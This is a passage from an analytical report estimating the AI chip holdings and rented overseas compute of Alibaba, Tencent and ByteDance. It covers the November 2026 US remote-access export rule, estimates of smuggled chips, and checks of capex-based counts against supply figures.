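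The number of chips depends heavily on whether the $6.8 billion was for buying or renting. At Aolani's reported cost, that sum would buy about 98,000 B200s. In China's grey market, three years' rent for a B300 server roughly equals its price. If the same ratio applied to B200s abroad, the money would rent about 294,000 of them for one year.

A third kind of overseas spending pays for data centre construction rather than chips. *Malaysia's Data Center Boom* reports that ByteDance allocated $350 million to building data centres around Johor.

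### Alibaba and Tencent abroad

The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in South-East Asian data centres by late 2025. Reuters relayed the report in *China’s tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips* (2025) but could not verify it. Training abroad reportedly increased after the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025.

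One of Alibaba's arrangements has since become public. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor belonging to the Malaysian group YTL (as cited in Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). This does not establish who owns the chips, and there is no reliable count of them. On 24 November 2026 the United States put Speedmatrix on its trade blacklist, along with Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

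Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to one source in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report. No site for these chips is known. Alibaba's planned overseas spending on Nvidia hardware was larger. Both plans apparently mixed buying with renting, so neither budget directly gives the number of chips owned.

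Some of Tencent's 137 billion yuan of computing prepayments in 2026 may also have gone abroad. Tencent has not given a division by country.

### Why a dollar could buy more abroad

Chinese companies use computing abroad mainly to get access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300. US rules bar their sale to China, and the relaxation that allowed some H200 sales excluded them, as The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* notes. Until November 2026, however, a Chinese company could rent Blackwell chips from a foreign owner.

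The table compares the cost of computing power based on the price of complete equipment. The B200's price uses an exchange rate of 7 yuan to the dollar. The H200's price assumes the same server and networking cost as the H20's.

| Chip and place | All-in price, yuan | H100e per chip | Yuan per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 in China, 2024 | 170,000 | 0.15 | 1.13 million |
| Nvidia H200 in China, January 2026 | 270,000 | 1.0 | 270,000 |
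| Huawei Ascend 910C in China, start of 2026 | 170,000 | 0.77 | 220,000 |
| Nvidia B200 abroad, at Aolani's reported cost | 486,000 | 2.5 | 190,000 |
| Nvidia B200 abroad, at $50,000 | 350,000 | 2.5 | 140,000 |

A dollar spent on B200s abroad bought six to eight times as much computing power as a dollar spent on H20s in China, but only 1.1 to 1.6 times as much as a dollar spent on Huawei's 910C. The real advantage over the 910C is probably larger, because the 910C may not reach its rated speed and Nvidia's software is easier to work with for companies that already use it.

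Epoch AI's estimates for whole data centres are weak evidence on price, although they seem to show a larger difference. The Nusajaya campus cost about $31,000 per H100e, against $68,000 for the VNET campus in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI thinks is full of 910Cs. Both campuses cost about $38 million per megawatt, as does Batam. The difference in cost per H100e therefore mostly reflects how much computing the chips do with a given amount of electricity, which is 2.2 times as much at Nusajaya as at the VNET campus.

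### Estimates of remotely accessed computing

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese users have access to about 1.03 million H100e in data centres abroad, with a range of 0.6 million to 1.8 million. This is the least certain part of its national count.

The estimate comes from another Monte Carlo simulation, which assigns a range of computing power to each known project. The projects include clusters dedicated to ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in South-East Asia, as well as American, European and other Asian data centres linked to Chinese customers by tender documents or press reports. A project with a confirmed number of GPUs, such as one for INF Tech, gets a narrow range. A multiplier then accounts for undiscovered access.

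The Oracle cluster in Johor is the largest source of uncertainty. At 625,000 H100e, it would account for 61% of the median and would alone exceed the low end of the full range. If ByteDance rented only half of the cluster, the total would be about 300,000 H100e lower before any multiplier is applied.

The multiplier is harder to defend because there is, by definition, no evidence about undiscovered access. If the known projects came to a hypothetical 800,000 H100e, a multiplier of 1.1 would give 880,000 and one of 1.5 would give 1.2 million. ChinaTalk considers smaller specialist clouds the least understood source of access. It asked the four largest US cloud companies what share of their computing served Chinese companies, and none would say.

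The estimate is also probably too low for late 2026. ChinaTalk published it by May 2026, and the new buildings at Nusajaya have since added 302,000 H100e, though some of that capacity may serve other customers.

I don't think the delay in sending data over long distances prevents Chinese companies from using this computing for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk thinks it probably does. During training, the chips mainly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, so a delay of a fraction of a second to Beijing hardly matters. Companies were also reportedly training models outside China. AsiaOne reports that after the United States restricted remote access, the AI developer Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next main model, and its competitor Moonshot warned of much longer gaps between releases.

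King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a far wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The top figure is all the computing power available for anyone to rent, so Chinese companies could reach it only by renting all of it. To calculate it, King starts with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and removes sales to China and to companies that don't run clouds, which leaves 16 million. Subtracting what the leading US AI developers use leaves 11 million, and further deductions leave 9 million.

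The bottom figure is the sum of reported arrangements, and King thinks the true number is probably close to it if the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's median is about 50% higher, which is fairly close for this subject. But both estimates depend on press reports about a few projects in South-East Asia, so an error in the reports about Johor would affect both.

### The US rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule on remote access. Because it is an "interim final" rule, it took effect on publication three days later, without waiting for the comment period to end on 19 January 2027.

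The main part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence from anyone who exports advanced chips, ships them between foreign countries or transfers them within one, if they know the chips will give certain companies "a significant volume of computing power". It covers companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is, and officials decide applications case by case.

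The requirement also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts supplying large amounts of computing to a Chinese company after the chips arrive, its owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, needs a licence. A data centre that already supplied such a company has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), at one data centre or across linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

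**12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s**

The threshold is equivalent to about 300 B200s, at 2.5 H100e each. The Aolani cluster would be roughly 120 times that size, and dividing it among several buildings would not bring it under the limit if they worked as one network.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these as monthly reports. Oracle can therefore still bring chips into Johor for other customers without this licence, but it needs a licence under the remote-access provision if it knows that a large amount of the computing is for ByteDance. Aolani, which has a Cayman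 Islands holding company, appears to need a licence under both provisions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use. The exemption could matter a great deal for ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommending videos, and for Alibaba's shopping sites. Chips in Johor may need a remote-access licence to train a language model but not to rank videos, and an analyst can't tell from outside the building which they are doing.

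### Reading overseas spending from 2027

If Oracle and Aolani get no licences and stop serving ByteDance, ByteDance will lose the use of up to 286,000 accelerators, but its holdings will stay the same because the rule does not change who owns a chip. An estimate of the computing it could use in 2026 therefore may not hold for 2027.

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are already moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips, according to AsiaOne's sources. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware. Alibaba plans to spend more on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, and ByteDance more on its own designs while still buying from Huawei and Cambricon. The companies haven't settled the amounts because they don't yet know how strictly Washington will enforce the rule.

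A company that shifts from renting chips to buying them can increase its holdings while its usable computing power shrinks. Suppose Tencent had planned to spend 15 billion yuan, half of its 30 billion, on renting B200s abroad. At 6.7 yuan to the dollar and a yearly rent per chip of a third of Aolani's reported cost, it would have had about 97,000 chips, or 240,000 H100e, for a year. If it instead bought Ascend 910Cs at September's all-in price of 190,000 yuan each, its capex would rise by 15 billion yuan and its holdings by 79,000 chips, or 61,000 H100e. It would have about a quarter as much computing power in the first year, and the purchased chips would need about four years to do the work the rented ones could do in one.

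Tencent may not be able to make that purchase. Chinese factories can't keep up with demand, and the November rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A company that moves money out of its overseas budget could use it for prepayments or higher prices, or leave it unspent. Three of AsiaOne's sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one expects Tencent's overall spending to fall in 2027. If "overall spending" includes rent and prepayments, it could fall while capex payments stay near their peak, as Tencent forecasts.

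Plans for data centres abroad will be an even less reliable guide to chip numbers than before. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa (2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*) that up to half of the capacity already signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen". Operators had reserved electricity years ahead to fix its price, sometimes keeping half of it for Chinese customers. An analyst who estimated accelerator numbers from those contracts would count chips that nobody had ordered, for tenants who may now need a US licence to use them.

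## Testing the results against the number of chips sold to China

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance cannot together own more accelerators in mainland China than suppliers have delivered there. An estimate of their holdings there based on capex must therefore be lower than the estimated supply, by enough to account for the chips other buyers bought. Supply estimates start from what sellers earned or manufactured, so they don't depend on a guess about the share of capex spent on chips.

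The test covers only chips on the mainland. ChinaTalk's headline figure of 2.8 million H100e for China, for example, includes about a million H100e that Chinese users access remotely, which must be subtracted before the comparison.

### Official sales and Chinese production

Epoch AI estimates how much of Nvidia's AI revenue each quarter came from each type of chip, then divides by that chip's price. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025. At $11,400 each, that is about 400,000 chips, or 61,000 H100e. Nvidia never reported revenue for the A800 and H800, so Epoch AI infers it from China's 19% share of data-centre sales at the time. It also assumes that Chinese customers bought 10% to 20% of all A100s before the 2022 controls. The resulting median estimate of official Nvidia sales to China since 2022 is 400,000 H100e.

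Huawei does not publish its chip volumes, so Epoch AI combines estimates from outside analysts. It assigns every Ascend chip to China because it has found no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. It estimates Huawei's 2025 production at 800,000 chips.

ChinaTalk counts chip by chip and includes smaller makers. Its tally, published in spring 2026, runs back to 2020.

| Chip or maker | Chips | H100e |
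|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| Nvidia A100, A800 and H800 | 435,000 | 217,000 |
| AMD | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 71,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu), Cambricon and Hygon | 530,000 | 96,000 |
| Five smaller makers | 195,000 | 37,000 |
| **Total** | **4.41 million** | **1.37 million** |

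ChinaTalk took its Nvidia, AMD and Huawei figures largely from Epoch AI, so agreement between the two sources does not independently confirm the figures. ChinaTalk's counts for several of the smallest chipmakers end in June 2025, so they are probably too low by now.

A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100e if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, or 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports, based on customs records, that about 10% of the AI computing power sold worldwide since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. Ten per cent of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would be 2 million, although the customs data may cover a longer period. Both figures are compatible with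 the tally, but the customs figure is well above it unless smuggled chips make up the difference.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two approaches to estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The first starts from indictments and press investigations. The alleged cases total 282,000 H100e, nearly all of it in servers diverted from Supermicro (141,000) and chips missing from Megaspeed's data centres (111,000). Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of all smuggling, though the true share could be from 10% to 80%. It also deducts for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. The median estimate is 530,000 H100e.

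The second method starts from the market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each one sells in a year (204 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers, which gives 700,000 chips. The combined figure gives more weight to the first method, which uses more specific evidence.

For 2025 alone, Epoch AI's median estimate is 280,000 chips, or 480,000 H100e, while ChinaTalk estimates 216,000 chips, or 312,000 H100e. Epoch AI's chip count is about 30% higher, and its average computing power per chip is about 19% higher because it assumes that about half of the chips were Blackwells. Both estimates build on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000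 H100s, but it called the data patchy and likely unreliable.

Trade records have since added some evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the average value of the Supermicro servers, that would buy about 96,000 chips, or 170,000 H100e, through Malaysia alone.

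### Supply and spending in 2025

Estimating the supply for calendar 2025 requires a few assumptions. Subtracting the million or so H20s sold in 2024 from ChinaTalk's total leaves about 500,000 for early 2025. Huawei's 800,000 chips come to 550,000 H100e if all 650,000 910Cs date from 2025 and the rest were 910Bs. The table's other assumptions are that the smaller Chinese makers delivered half of their chips to date in 2025 and that AMD delivered nearly all of its China-specific chips that year.

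| Supply to mainland China, 2025 | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 500,000 | 75,000 |
| AMD MI308X | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Huawei | 800,000 | 550,000 |
| Other Chinese makers | 600,000 | 100,000 |
| **Official and domestic** | **1.93 million** | **745,000** |
| Smuggled | 280,000 | 480,000 |
| **Everything** | **2.21 million** | **1.23 million** |

Alibaba's capex for the year was about 123 billion yuan, counting half of what it spent between October 2025 and March 2026. Tencent's was 79 billion. ByteDance reportedly spent 150 billion worldwide, and the share that went to the mainland is the least certain input. The low case uses the disputed 45%, the central case uses 75%, which is a guess, and the high case uses 100%. All three cases count Alibaba's and Tencent's entire capex as mainland spending, which probably overstates it a little.

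| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending in China, billion yuan | 269 | 314 | 352 |
| Chip share | 40% | 55% | 75% |
| Accelerators | 570,000 | 1.02 million | 1.89 million |
| Fraction of official and domestic chips | 29% | 53% | 98% |
| H100e | 95,000 | 470,000 | 1.2 million |
| Fraction of official and domestic H100e | 13% | 63% | 160% |

The accelerator counts use all-in prices of 190,000, 170,000 and 140,000 yuan. The H100e figures use the same ratios as the Alibaba calculation, with 0.15, 0.46 and 0.77 H100e for every 170,000 yuan of equipment.

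The high case fails this test because it would leave about 45,000 chips for all other buyers in China combined, and China Mobile alone had sought roughly that many in a single tender the year before. It fails by a wider margin in H100 equivalents, because it would require 1.55 million 910Cs and Huawei had delivered about 650,000.

The central case passes this test, but it seems to include too many fast chips. It implies that the three companies bought about 510,000 910Cs, nearly four-fifths of the total, yet ByteDance bought almost no Ascends in 2025. If ByteDance's chips were all as slow as the H20 and the other two companies kept the central mix, the estimate would fall from 470,000 to about 355,000 H100e. Even then, Alibaba and Tencent would have needed half of Huawei's 910Cs.

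The South China Morning Post's sources said that ByteDance spent about 85 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the same supply figures. At the price of a bare card, that would buy over a million H20s, twice as many as Nvidia sold to all of China that year. At the all-in price, it would buy 500,000, equal to Nvidia's total H20 sales to China. Unless the figure is wrong, much of the money must have gone on chips outside the mainland or on orders that Nvidia never filled. ByteDance's mainland share may well be below 75%.

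### The 2025 test in money

Comparing spending on chips, rather than the number of chips, avoids treating a cheap T-Head card and an expensive Ascend as equal. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) puts Huawei's revenue from AI processors at $7.5 billion in 2025, or about 54 billion yuan. The H20s cost roughly 41 billion yuan and AMD's chips 3 billion. The smaller makers' chips add 27 billion yuan, assuming a price of 45,000 yuan each, which is between T-Head's and Cambricon's average revenue per chip.

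**54 + 41 + 3 + 27 = 125 billion yuan of chips**

The bare chip accounts for about half of the all-in price of both the H20 and the 910C, so complete equipment containing those chips would cost about 250 billion yuan. The central estimate for the three companies is 173 billion yuan, or 69% of that total. The high estimate is 264 billion yuan, which is more than the whole market.

This also limits the chip share. If the three companies had bought all 250 billion yuan of equipment, it would have made up 80% of their mainland spending, but they didn't buy all of it. In Caijing's 2024 figures, with ByteDance added, state telecom operators and local bodies accounted for 35% of the spending. If such buyers took 35% of the equipment in 2025, the three companies' chip share would be about 52%. That is slightly below the central 55% and makes 75% very hard to defend for the group as a whole, though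 one company's share could still be that high.

### What can open a gap

When the two sides disagree, the cause may lie in timing, in what the money bought or in who else was buying.

| Cause | Effect on the comparison | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Prepayments | Spending runs ahead of supply, then falls behind | Deposits grow on the balance sheet faster than equipment does |
| Stock not yet installed | None, if the company already owns the chips | Electricity use and depreciation lag behind purchases |
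| Servers without accelerators | Spending stays too high | The company reports buying more CPUs or storage |
| Grey-market premiums | The chip count is too high, but H100e may be about right | Resale prices, and fast chips that no official seller supplied |
| State bodies and smaller firms | Supply exceeds the three companies' purchases | Public tenders and telecom operators' budgets |
| Wrong chip share | A similar gap every year | A disclosed processor budget, or a supplier's sales to that company |

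When companies pay for chips before they arrive, the resulting gap between estimated purchases and sales closes on delivery, so comparing totals over two or three years shrinks it. If the estimate assumes too high a chip share of capex, or companies keep buying many ordinary servers, the gap keeps growing in absolute terms. These two causes are difficult to tell apart from outside, but the distinction matters little for a chip count because the correction for both is to assume that a smaller share of capex goes to accelerators.

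Uninstalled chips in a company's warehouse appear in both capex and supply, so they can't explain a gap between the two, but they can explain why a count based on electricity is lower. Chips still at a server assembler can make supply exceed capex for a while, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips when Nvidia delivers them to the assembler, before the final buyer receives them. That paper's count excludes chips that Nvidia still holds.

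If a company buys chips on the grey market, the estimate can greatly overstate its chip count while getting its computing power nearly right. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and by April 2026 a B300 cost 875,000 yuan as part of a server. At that price, 10 billion yuan of equipment spending would buy about 11,400 B300s, or 29,000 H100e, leaving networking aside. The central inputs would convert the same spending into 59,000 chips and 27,000 H100e, making the chip count about five times too high. Epoch AI doesn't know how far the buyers of smuggled chips overlap with Nvidia's official Chinese customers. Since many large companies avoid having such chips on their books, the total of official and domestic chips is the better ceiling for these three companies.

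Purchases by other buyers affect the chip count more than smuggling does. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* lists the three big telecom operators alongside Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance as leading corporate investors, and government spending as a separate source of funds. An estimate that assigns 90% of supply to Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance should therefore be rejected, even though it fits within the total.

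### Repeating the test for 2026

Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, projects that AI infrastructure capex by large Chinese companies will rise 103% this year to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion). Its survey covers 13 firms:

- Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu
- Huawei, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom
- the AI developers Zhipu and MiniMax
- the data-centre operators GDS, VNET, RangeIDC and Aofei

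ByteDance is not on the list, but Rhodium Group also calls ByteDance's enlarged plan the biggest contributor to this year's growth, which makes sense only if the 932 billion includes it. If the total excludes ByteDance, the mismatch below is larger.

The growth rate implies 459 billion yuan for 2025, or about $64 billion. Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms' AI spending to trail US peers* (2026) reports that Moody's, the credit-rating agency, puts total capex at China's leading technology companies at $65 billion and expects $140–165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027. The two groups of companies may differ, so the match is only a rough check.

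For supply, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, based on how many chips each source of memory can support: 750,000 950PRs with conventional memory, 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled and smuggled HBM, and 320,000 950DTs, most of them with Chinese HBM. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales comes to about 90,000 chips at $27,000 each. For the smaller Chinese makers, the table uses double their 2025 number, a generous assumption given that IDC counted only 133,000 chips shipped by T-Head in the first half.

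| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, billion yuan | 459 | 932 | +103% |
| Official and domestic chips | 1.93 million | 2.79 million | +45% |
| Official and domestic H100e | 745,000 | 1.17 million | +57% |
| Chips implied by central inputs | 1.49 million | 3.02 million | +103% |
| Implied chips as a fraction of supply | 77% | 108% | |

For 2026, the central inputs imply more chips than suppliers can deliver. The low case, with a 40% share and a price of 190,000 yuan per chip, gives 1.96 million chips, which is within the available supply. The high case gives 5 million, far more than suppliers can deliver.

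Spending per chip delivered rose by 40%, from about 238,000 to 334,000 yuan, a calculation that doesn't depend on any assumption about the chip share. Higher hardware prices explain part of the increase, as the all-in price of a 910C rose by about 12% between January and September. The rest must come from some mix of deposits for chips due in 2027, ordinary servers, buildings and purchases abroad. GDS and VNET, for instance, mostly build data centres for tenants who bring their own chips, so including them lowers the group's average chip share.

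For a single pair of inputs for this group in 2026, an analyst could use 190,000 yuan per accelerator and a share of 45–50%. That gives 2.2 million to 2.45 million accelerators, or 79% to 88% of supply, and leaves some for the buyers Rhodium Group did not survey. A share of 55% is too high for the whole group, though it may still suit ByteDance, which rents most of its buildings.

Tencent's large computing prepayments do not explain the mismatch, because Tencent keeps them outside its capex.

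### When the supply figure is the one to doubt

The supply estimates are also uncertain. ChinaTalk is confident in its national total only to within an order of magnitude, but the uncertainty varies a great deal between suppliers. Its range for legal foreign chips is relatively narrow, at 395,000 to 570,000 H100e, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. Its range for Chinese chips is wider, at 560,000 to 1.1 million. No estimate based on capex is accurate enough to justify rejecting Nvidia's reported sales, but one could give reason to question the estimates of Huawei's volumes.

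Epoch AI now estimates 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* treats the same number as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimates. With 400,000 instead, official and domestic supply in 2025 would fall to 1.53 million chips, or about 470,000 H100e. The original central estimate for the three companies would then account for all the computing power in that supply.

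Huawei's revenue doesn't settle how many chips it sold, because the $7.5 billion may or may not include servers and networking. If it was for bare chips, 800,000 of them would have cost about 67,000 yuan each, which is low for a year in which most were 910Cs, though possible with bulk discounts. At 400,000 chips, the price would have been 135,000 yuan each, well above any reported 910C price from that period. If the revenue includes complete servers and networking, at 170,000 yuan per chip, Huawei sold only about 320,000 chips. Any chips that Huawei installed in its own cloud would be in addition to these counts.

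Manufacturing evidence supports the higher number. Each 910C contains two processor dies, so making the 910Bs and 910Cs in ChinaTalk's tally would take about 1.9 million dies. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than 2 million for Huawei's shell companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Huawei could therefore have made that many chips without any dies made in China, provided it could also get the memory.

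Analysts should raise the supply estimate when even the low estimate of chips bought, converted from reported capex, leaves too few for other buyers. For 2025, the low estimate is 570,000 chips, only 37% of the reduced supply of 1.53 million, which leaves enough for other buyers. For 2026, if Huawei's output were half of Epoch AI's estimate, supply would be about 2.04 million chips, and the low estimate of 1.96 million would take 96% of it. An analyst who had already removed prepayments and overseas purchases from the spending would then have good reason to raise the Huawei figure.

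A company's direct disclosure of its chip numbers can also justify correcting a supply estimate, and it is stronger evidence than any conversion from capital expenditure. For example, Alibaba's statement that T-Head had delivered 560,000 chips by April should replace the 470,000 in ChinaTalk's tally. ByteDance's unconfirmed budgets should not change a supply estimate, because the uncertainty about where it spent the money is larger than the disagreement over Huawei.
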